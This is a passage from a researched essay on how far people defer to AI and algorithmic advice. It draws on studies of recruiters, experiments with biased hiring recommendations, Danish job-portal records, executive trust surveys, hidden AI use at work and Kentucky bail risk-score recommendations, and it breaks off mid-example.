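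Her argument has some merit. A manager who tells an assistant to set aside applicants without a nursing licence has made that decision, even though the assistant does the sorting, because the instruction needs no interpretation. But if the instruction is to find strong communicators, the person or bot applying it largely decides who counts as one. A recruiter who passes on the results almost blindly won't find out how the bot applied her instruction.

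### One vacancy, from job description to summary

No participant described every stage of a single vacancy, so the one that follows combines accounts from several of them.

The use of AI begins with the job description. One director of recruitment used AI to look for patterns among the people his team had been talking to and to build a profile of the ideal candidate. The job description and interview plan both came from that profile. At another employer, Google's Gemini transcribed the recruiter's conversation with the hiring manager and sorted it into themes. The hiring manager defines the job and often chooses who is hired.

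The next step is the search for candidates. Surati and colleagues catalogued the hiring software that participants mentioned and found that the most common AI function was filtering candidate databases, a function that existed before ChatGPT. One recruiter had ChatGPT write her search queries. When the results were poor, she sometimes fixed the query herself, but often she tried the tool again later. Another recruiter still searched by hand because she found better candidates that way.

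AI can also supply the interview questions. The director who used Gemini's themes as questions for the interviewers said his team didn't have to do much to the output. Two other recruiters asked ChatGPT to explain technical jobs they didn't understand and to write questions about them.

The same director's team also had AI write the scoring rubric, the list of qualities on which interviewers rate each candidate. Once, they used it without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that the seventh item did not belong, and candidates ended up with inappropriate rankings.

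After the interview, an AI note-taker summarises what the candidate said. One recruiter pasted these summaries into the file for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. Another asked her tool to summarise a candidate's experience with large clients and copied the answer into the scorecard. The hiring manager then reads the scorecard and decides.

### Free choices with little effective authority

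Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions. Recruiters and hiring managers keep their formal authority, but they have little effective authority if different AI output would have led to a different hire.

Suppose 200 people apply, an AI passes 15% of them, and a recruiter reads those 30 applications and picks one person. The AI changes the outcome whenever it rejects the applicant the recruiter would have picked from all 200. If it selects at random, this happens for 85% of vacancies. If it matches the recruiter's priorities well enough to pass that applicant 95% of the time, it happens for 5%. The recruiter's experience is the same in both cases, with 30 plausible applicants and a free choice. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to read a sample of the 170 rejected applications.

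A rubric can settle the result even when a person gives every score. Here an interviewer has rated two candidates out of 10:

| | Technical skill | Communication | Total if both count equally | Total if communication counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Candidate B | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

The interviewer's opinions of the two people are the same in both totals, but the weights determine who gets the job.

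Small effects can also add up. Suppose AI is used at four stages of hiring and has a 10% chance at each stage of changing who is eventually hired. If the changes are independent and never cancel out, AI would change about a third of hires (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%), even though its help would seem minor at every stage.

Recruiters could rely on other people's work before AI, by copying an old job advertisement or borrowing another firm's interview questions. An AI-written rubric changes nothing if it matches what the recruiter would have written. A recruiter who reads and edits an AI's draft keeps authority over it, while the recruiters who gave up the most authority used the output without reading it.

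The recruiters may have had good reason to defer to AI. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. However, any interview provides more information than a résumé, so this does not show that AI judges the same material better than a recruiter would. One chief executive interviewed by Surati and colleagues had been reluctant to hire an applicant because somebody on the chief executive's team already knew her. ChatGPT may have corrected a prejudice by putting the applicant on the shortlist, since she then did well on a take-home task and got the job.

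### Pressure to use the tools

Many participants had not freely chosen to use AI. One said that using it to be more productive would be a corporate goal the following year, and that each employee had to look for ways to use it more. Another said the company was asking them to use it. Some saw colleagues closing cases faster, and one director thought companies without AI would die.

Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure. Participants said that people now applied for jobs they were plainly unsuited to, such as a salesperson applying to be a content editor, and recruiters turned to automated filters to cope with the volume. Recruiters also stopped trusting good résumés. A close match with the job description had once excited them, but now it made them suspect that a chatbot had written the résumé. One recruiter treated bold type as a warning sign.

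Some recruiters responded by relying more on gut feeling and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, which they thought AI could not assess. This is the opposite of deference, but it is not obviously an improvement, since one recruiter who worked this way said it left a lot of room for her own bias. A recruiter can therefore rely too much on software to remove 170 applicants and then too much on intuition to choose among the rest.

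The benefits seem to have been modest. One participant said AI saved 60% of the day, but others spent much of the saved time writing prompts or checking whether applicants were real. A recruiter who used AI constantly said nobody's placement numbers had gone "through the roof".

### Loss of skill

Reviewing an AI's work takes skill, and some participants thought they were losing it or had never acquired it. The recruiter who had ChatGPT write technical questions said she would know far more if somebody had trained her in the technology. Instead, she said, she was reading from a prompter and "you might as well put me out of a job". A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. The chief executive no longer wanted to read résumés, and compared reading them to reading a book.

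Others had learned from AI. One recruiter can now write Excel formulas that ChatGPT used to write for her. Surati and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, and they worded their question to make lost skills easier to admit, which may have led more people to report them. Still, if recruiters can't tell whether a screening question makes sense, being allowed to change it gives them little control.

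The study relies on what participants remembered and were willing to report. Three withheld details because of company policy, and some may have played down their use of AI to protect their reputation. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn took part, and recruiters who avoid generative AI were not eligible. The researchers had no logs of actual decisions, so they could not check whether AI had changed who got a job.

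### An experiment with biased recommendations

The chief executive who hired the shortlisted applicant valued ChatGPT because she thought it was unbiased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI that recommends candidates is biased. They recruited 528 Americans online to screen candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, as indicated by their names and the student or cultural associations on their résumés. These four were equally qualified and the fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention chose two people from one group and one from the other.

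Each participant screened for up to four vacancies, the first without AI. For the others, in random order, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias copied the rate at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed it. The results for high-status jobs were:

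| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants chose even-handedly without the AI and followed its advice whichever group it favoured. Reversing the severe bias changed which group got the majority in about 81% of cases (90.4% minus 9.3%), so the AI had most of the effective authority over that question. The near-perfect match at moderate bias may overstate how closely people followed the AI, because it sometimes favoured one group and sometimes the other, and rejections in the two directions would partly cancel out in the average.

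Applying the 81% to real vacancies would be a mistake. Participants had four minutes and four equally good candidates, so following a recommendation was a sensible way to break the tie and did not mean interviewing anyone less qualified. They also couldn't easily have spotted a moderate bias, since each of them saw at most one vacancy with it. The harm from such a bias builds up over hundreds of vacancies, but a recruiter judges one at a time. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted a bad candidate on its advice.

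Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how they used it. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs than with no AI. Participants gave these ratings at the end, and Wilson and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to help. The test uses reaction times to detect unconscious associations, here between race and status. Participants who had taken it chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The change was in how far their choices followed racial stereotypes, and the researchers did not report that the test made participants follow the AI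 any less. Participants also showed some resistance to obvious bias, departing from severely biased recommendations in roughly 10 to 15% of cases.

The participants were not professional recruiters. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, and experience did not noticeably affect their choices, but that is weak evidence about people who screen résumés every day. Research on professionals is mixed. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they made less effort. They also describe a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting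 that even experienced recruiters who express scepticism about AI may accept its feedback when its recommendations are inconsistent.

### Recruiters who overrule the software

For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring* (2024), Fernandez Cruz interviewed 42 American recruiters in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Most used LinkedIn's search and recommendation tool, and they often set its suggestions aside because they thought they knew better what a manager wanted. Six kept strictly to the listed requirements, some because they knew little about the organisation they were recruiting for. This fits the puzzle experiments, where people relied most on an adviser when they had no firm view of their own.

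Knowing the employer did not always make recruiters' choices fairer. Some recruiters judged "polish" from profile photos or used graduation dates to guess candidates' ages. One would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm because the candidate's profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. Overrides like these show that recruiters have effective authority, but not that they use it well.

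A recruiter's power to overrule AI also depends on what the software allows. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and other HR staff in 2020. One distrusted AI matches and searched as manually as possible, but noticed that recruiting websites were removing the manual options. After another recruiter "liked" several profiles of Google employees, the tool suggested only other Google employees. One HR analyst said that where AI scored applicants' assessments, staff rarely reviewed those with the lowest scores.

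Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, observed hiring decisions directly, which avoids errors of memory. They spent 726 hours at a multinational company that received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm scored how closely their traits matched those of the firm's top performers. The HR team planned to reject everyone below a fixed score, but soon began to move the cut-off. The team required at least 85% for a popular management programme in Germany and less where applicants were scarce. Staff also let through people who had narrowly missed the cut-off. Later, managers rejected candidates with scores of 92%. One man received a job offer only because recruiters had not applied the algorithm to him; his score would have ruled him out.

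Yet a sales manager at the same company could not hire his own intern. The intern had done well in the job but scored 30% on the games, and HR insisted on treating all applicants consistently. The intern himself thought the games' assessment of his concentration was "kind of true". The manager knew the most about the intern, but HR staff had the effective authority, and they bent the rule for some candidates and enforced it for others.

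People can also influence a recommendation before any recruiter sees it. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years studying developers who set out to build a hiring system without the help of hiring experts. The developers ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, so a recruiter who defers to such a system is partly deferring to other recruiters.

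### A Danish job portal

The largest set of records comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and invite suitable people to consider a job. Since 2023, Jobindex has first shown them a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters skipped the list in 21,695 of them, or 37%, so they were not following it automatically.

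The study measured gender balance, using women's chance of selection divided by men's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.70 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.85 |
| – those taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – those found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

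Recruiters who checked the list used their own judgement, and this changed who heard about a job, even though the portal hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they took from the list, but it would have been 0.71 if they had contacted the AI's top recommendations for those jobs.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce fairer lists than either alone. The evidence for that is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. This seems to have mattered, because the ratio for the AI's own lists was 0.71 for jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for jobs where they didn't check it. The same algorithm produced all the lists, so this gap of about 0.03 presumably reflects differences between the jobs,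 which would account for most of the 0.04 gap between recruiters who used the AI and those who did not. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired, so we can't tell from its records whether recruiters who departed from the AI's list found better candidates.

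## Executives who trust AI more than their own judgement, and what people say in public

The recruiters told interviewers that the final decision was theirs, but in anonymous surveys some executives say they trust AI more than their own judgement. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports a survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. In August 2026, Charter questioned 5,002 American office workers who used AI in their jobs. It found that 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of managers but only 16.3% of staff who managed nobody.

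### What executives admit in surveys

Charter surveyed 503 executives, so sampling error could move their figure by about four percentage points either way. That could explain the small difference between executives and managers, but not why both groups were twice as likely as other staff to trust AI over themselves. The figures leave out people who don't use AI and companies with fewer than 100 employees. About two-thirds of the executives did not say they trusted AI more than themselves.

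Press reports paraphrase Charter's question, but its exact wording matters a lot. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, says it was about work decisions, so one executive may have been thinking of a sales forecast and another of whom to promote. Executives can also be right to trust AI over their own judgement when it is more accurate, and they often have to make decisions on subjects they know little about.

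According to Batchelder, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-checked AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to say they used outputs they doubted, though that ratio doesn't show how common the habit is. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives do this because they are less likely to lose their jobs over a mistake. If he is right, they aren't doing it to protect themselves from blame, since they have little blame to fear.

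Elliott also points out that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders need, while its gaps show in the details their staff work on. He describes a chief financial officer who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her about it. She has spent weeks on the campaign and knows things nobody typed into the chatbot. But she wants her budget approved, so a second opinion could be useful. If the finance chief gives ChatGPT's objections more weight than her answers, the marketing chief loses effective authority over the campaign, and much of that authority may pass to the chatbot.

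WalkMe, a subsidiary of the business software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software. Its survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries found a wider gap between executives and staff, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*.

| Survey | Statement | Executives | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Trust AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% | 16.3% |
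| Charter | At least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation | 85% | 56% |
| WalkMe | Trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% | 9% |

The strongest claims come from a survey for Confluent, which sells software that delivers up-to-date data to other programs. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% of the British business leaders surveyed said they used AI to make most of their decisions. 70% said they second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed with them, and 46% said they relied on AI more than on colleagues' advice. CMOtech UK reports that the market research agency 3Gem questioned 200 leaders in the second half of 2025, so each figure could be off by about seven percentage points.

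Second-guessing yourself when a competent adviser disagrees is sensible, and it isn't the same as giving in. The figure for colleagues is more worrying, because colleagues often know things about the business that nobody has told the AI. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) also reports that 65% of the leaders felt decisions had become less collaborative. Confluent had a commercial interest in the answers, because it sells data streaming. The survey found that 91% would feel more confident using AI with real-time data and that 67% planned to invest in data streaming. SAP, which also sells AI to businesses, published a similar finding in 2025, that about 74% of executives had more confidence in AI than in colleagues or friends for business advice (Fortune, 2025).

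*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of more than 1,000 American workers said they relied on human judgement first, either their own or that of coworkers and managers. The survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. It asked a different question from Charter's, and both results can be true because someone can consult their own judgement first and still drop it when the AI disagrees.

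### Reported trust and reported use

All of these surveys collected anonymous statements. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to play AI down, but nobody observed the respondents' decisions. As Peck notes, Charter did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice when the consequences are serious.

Other surveys suggest that many executives barely use AI. Charter has also reported that the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% did not use it at all. Futurism's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning*, which appears to describe the same research, puts average use at 1.5 hours a week.

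It's hard to see how most leaders could make most of their decisions with AI in so little time. Confluent's respondents may have counted any decision in which AI played a small part. The samples also differ, since Charter excluded people who don't use AI. Executives may also have used AI more by August 2026. But Bloom's team worked with central banks and had no software to sell, so its figures are a good reason to doubt that 62% of business leaders use AI for most of their decisions.

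In surveys that find heavy use alongside low trust, the users and the sceptics may also be different people. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports a survey of more than 18,000 members of the public in 23 markets. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, concludes that people say they don't trust AI but use it anyway. In Canada, seven in ten said human oversight remained essential, and 13% had recently used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Those 13% could all be among the three in ten who didn't say oversight was essential, so it's possible that nobody contradicted themselves.

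Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for SAS, a company that sells data and AI software. Nearly 90% said AI agents had some part in decisions at their organisation, while only 66% said they trusted such agents. So at least about 24% said agents had a part in decisions without saying they trusted them (90 + 34 − 100). But many of these people may not have chosen to use the agents or followed their advice.

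### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment published by Harvard Business Review in 2025. Researchers showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone submitted a second forecast.

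The two groups started with similar forecasts. After consulting ChatGPT, participants raised theirs by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than the original ones in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the discussion group.

This is better evidence of deference than any of the surveys because people recorded a forecast before seeing the advice. But the size of the change alone doesn't give the weight of advice, which also depends on what ChatGPT recommended. People moved about halfway towards its suggested prices if those were $10 above their first forecasts on average, but only about a sixth of the way if they were $30 above.

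ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that some copied a figure from the screen, which would be deference whether or not they felt more confident.

The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. All the forecasts were for one company, Nvidia, so the optimists would have done better if its share price had risen further. The groups also differed in two ways, since one used ChatGPT alone and the other talked to peers without it. No group reconsidered its forecasts alone without ChatGPT, and no group discussed ChatGPT's answer together. Some of the benefit of peer discussion may come from averaging several people's views, which executives could also do while using AI.

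Independent research has also found this optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent trends in share prices too strongly, even though individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who showed one of these models Nvidia's rising chart would probably get a confident forecast of further gains. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also lacked live market data, which a newer system with web access would have.

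For other business forecasts, trusting AI may be the better choice. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes research in which AI predicted how new ventures would fare better than people did, and adding human judgement to the AI's made the forecasts worse. The task may explain part of the difference. A share price already reflects most of what investors have read about a company, so being trained on a great deal of text gives a model little advantage. Fewer people have studied a small venture, so that training could help more.

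### What it costs to admit using AI

People have a reason to play down AI even when it helps them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, which Reif and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025, named one such reason the "social evaluation penalty". *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* explains that observers may assume someone who used AI put in less effort, and then rate that person as less competent and less motivated.

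Doctors face a similar penalty from patients. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly. Some of the gap could be a reward for promising never to use AI.

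The largest set of experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. It comprised 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The AI vendor Datbot, summarising the results on its blog, says investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when they learned it had used AI to create an advertisement, and clients' trust in graphic designers who admitted using AI fell by 20%. The work was the same whether or not AI use was disclosed.

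Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing AI use as illegitimate, a departure from the proper way to do the job. The loss was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. It also persisted when the researchers worded the disclosure differently, made it compulsory or told participants about the AI beforehand.

Concealment carries a risk as well, because people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes them, as the University of Arizona reports. Suppose disclosure costs D in trust, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is p. Someone who cares only about their reputation does better to stay silent if

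p × E < D, or p < D / E.

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. The chance is probably far lower for a memo that a colleague drafted with a chatbot at home.

Calling AI a mere tool is a compromise between disclosure and silence, because the speaker admits using AI but claims the judgement as their own. Companies may also have legal reasons to describe software this way, as UnitedHealth did when it called its predictions a guide. The phrase may not protect the speaker's reputation, since other ways of wording a disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust.

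### Hidden AI use

In the Charter survey, 36% of AI users said they had concealed their use from a manager, colleague or client, according to International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026). Their most common reason was fear of seeming incompetent, which fits the experiments on how colleagues judge AI users.

Others hide their AI use to protect an advantage. TechRadar's *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* reports a survey by Use.AI, an AI company, of 13,276 people who use AI at work. It found that 36% had hidden their use from coworkers and 21% from their manager. Some 41% worried that others would find out how much time AI saved them and then expect the same speed in future.

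Younger workers in Britain are the most likely to use AI without their employer's knowledge, according to a survey of 2,000 workers that Imperial College London commissioned in September 2026. It released the results when it introduced a new division for adult learning. CDR's *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím* (2026) gives the share as 29% in Generation Z, 18% among millennials, 11% in Generation X and 6% among baby boomers. TechRadar's *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* adds that 35% of the youngest group felt dishonest about using AI. Some workers may not have been hiding their use deliberately, since their employer may never have asked.

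WalkMe's surveys, which asked the same questions a year apart, provide the best sign that concealment is falling. The share of American workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, and the share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). The 2026 survey had 2,037 participants, so these drops are too large to be sampling error, though a change in who answered could have contributed.

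Earlier surveys found similar levels of discomfort. In late 2024, 48% of desk workers surveyed by the workplace messaging company Slack were uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of workers think using AI makes them look lazy* (2024). *Shame, Stress, and Longer Hours* (2025) describes WalkMe's 2025 survey of just over 1,000 workers, in which 48.8% of all respondents and 53.4% of top executives said they hid their AI use to avoid judgement. The sample probably included few top executives, so the difference could be due to chance.

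WalkMe attributes the fall in concealment to workers becoming more comfortable with AI, which doesn't necessarily mean they defer to it less. Someone who once felt guilty about sending out a chatbot's report may now do so openly, or may no longer see it as passing off the chatbot's work as their own, and still rely on the chatbot just as much.

When employees hide their use of AI, managers also find it harder to see deference to it. A director who approves an analyst's recommendation may believe that someone with ten years' experience has thought it through. If the analyst copied it from ChatGPT, the director is deferring to an AI without knowing it, and wouldn't report this even when answering a survey about trust in AI honestly.

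### Leaders who praise AI and doubt it

Some leaders have the opposite gap, expressing more trust in AI publicly than they hold privately. *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 300 top executives at American companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in which 74% said they had projected more confidence in their AI strategy than they felt. Wakefield Research and KUNGFU.AI, a consultancy that sells AI strategy, produced the survey. A strategy is also broader than a recommendation, so an executive may trust AI's advice on a contract while doubting that the company's investment in AI will pay off.

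Their private doubts had some effect on their decisions. In the same survey, 88% said concerns about governance, risk or ethics had led their organisation to delay or stop an AI project that looked profitable. But nearly four in five said their organisation had shortened or overlooked testing to move faster.

Pressure from boards could explain some of the bravado. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing into AI. It also cites a report by Dataiku, which sells AI software, in which 80% felt their jobs were at risk if they could not show clear gains from AI that year. This makes the Charter result harder to interpret, because an executive who has spent months praising AI to the board may say the same in an anonymous survey, out of habit or because they have come to believe it.

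Employees overstate AI's value too. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* reports a JobAssist survey in which 39% of workers had drawn managers' attention to their use of AI even though they believed it hadn't helped. Another 34% had held back criticism because their leaders encouraged AI. TechRadar's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* reports that 48% of respondents to a survey by Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise at least some of the time. The same employee might boast about using a chatbot to a manager who has set a target for AI use and hide it from a client who would think less of the work.

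### Staff who bypass the tools

In WalkMe's survey of 14 countries, 54% of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33% had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg adds these together and describes roughly eight in ten workers as avoiding or rejecting AI. That overstates the avoidance, because the 54% includes workers who use AI every day and skipped it once. WalkMe also says the 33% are not resisting AI and that their employers have not reached them.

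In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26% of 918 employed Americans said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Refusing accurate help out of pride is algorithm aversion, and pride was the most common reason for limiting AI use (39%), ahead of distrust of its accuracy (33%).

But many workers have practical reasons to do a task by hand. In WalkMe's 2026 survey of American workers, only 24.6% said AI worked on the first try, and half said they had spent longer getting it to do a task than doing it by hand would have taken. Workers who skip the tool after that may be judging it accurately.

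Staff who use AI may not feel free to reject its advice. IBM, which sells AI to businesses, surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and 8,800 employees. It found that 41% of the HR heads believed employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI, and 43% of the employees said they were blamed when something went wrong with it. If staff are blamed for AI's failures, following its advice gives them little protection, unless they expect more blame for overriding it and being wrong.

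## Bail judges who were given a recommendation

Following AI may protect people from blame, but this is hard to show in an office, where software usually supplies new information along with its advice. An executive who adopts a chatbot's forecast may have learned something from it, or may just find it easier to defend later. Kentucky's bail courts make it possible to separate these explanations. Judges there could already hear each defendant's risk level when a June 2011 law added a recommendation for some levels. The risk score was a checklist, much simpler than modern AI, so a researcher can reconstruct every score and confirm that the law left the calculation unchanged.

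Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to measure the effect of a recommendation by itself. A prediction estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Turning that estimate into a recommendation for the judge also requires someone to choose how much risk is acceptable.

### Twelve questions and a phone call

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and an earlier felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could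 mention the risk level but did not give the points.

The judge mainly decided whether the defendant had to put up money to be released. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail until trial or until a judge changes the terms. From June 2011, the law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without money, for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

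The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. The recommendation covered scores below 14, whereas one that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

### Isolating the effect of the recommendation

Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, judges received a recommendation of lenient bail for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14, although the two posed nearly the same risk. Judges granted lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often to defendants just below the line than to those just above it.

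Part of that gap has other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants just below the line and "high" for those just above it, who were also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60% compared with 40%). Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points.

The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which they had not had to do before. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they were now hearing the level, regardless of the recommendation. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups had the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so any change in the gap in judges' decisions between the two groups should come from judges hearing the levels more often.

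| Line | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower line, the old gap was 80% of the new one (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, judges were hearing the level for the first time, which could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the upper line. The recommendation itself therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants just above the upper line, so the rate rose by roughly 30 to 40%.

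That range allows for uncertainty about the levels but not for chance. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the estimates of the old gaps are imprecise, and the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller. The law was about 150 pages long and also changed other things. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

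In a simpler comparison of all low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, or roughly half. The rate for high-risk defendants did not rise in the same way. The 15-point increase includes any effect of judges hearing the risk level more often.

Kentucky's judges kept most of their effective authority. Even after the increase, they required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Where the recommendation changed the outcome, the authority passed to the legislators who set the cut-off at 14, since the checklist would have produced the same scores with any cut-off.

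The law seems to have changed bail decisions more than it changed who was in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Bail decisions could change without much effect on incarceration because some defendants released without paying would otherwise have paid and gone home anyway. The effect may also have weakened over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an evaluation by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned.

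Albright applies the result to a common defence of software. When researchers found racial bias in an algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care, its developer replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements". Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

### Blame as a cost to the judge

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can ever prove that a person kept in jail would have caused no trouble. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders are in the same position.

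Albright builds a model on this asymmetry. Let m be the chance that a defendant released without money will miss court or face a new arrest, and M the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let d be the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, and K the cost the judge attaches to jailing someone. The model assumes that a judge who demanded money escapes blame if the defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime. The judge then grants lenient bail if

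m × M < d × K.

A lenient bail recommendation lowers M because the judge can say that the legislature advised the release. It does not change m if the judge already knew the risk level.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a visible mistake brings the judge 100 units of blame, jailing someone brings 20, and half of defendants can't pay. Demanding money then brings an expected 0.5 × 20 = 10 units. Suppose also that the recommendation cuts the blame for a mistake from 100 to 60.

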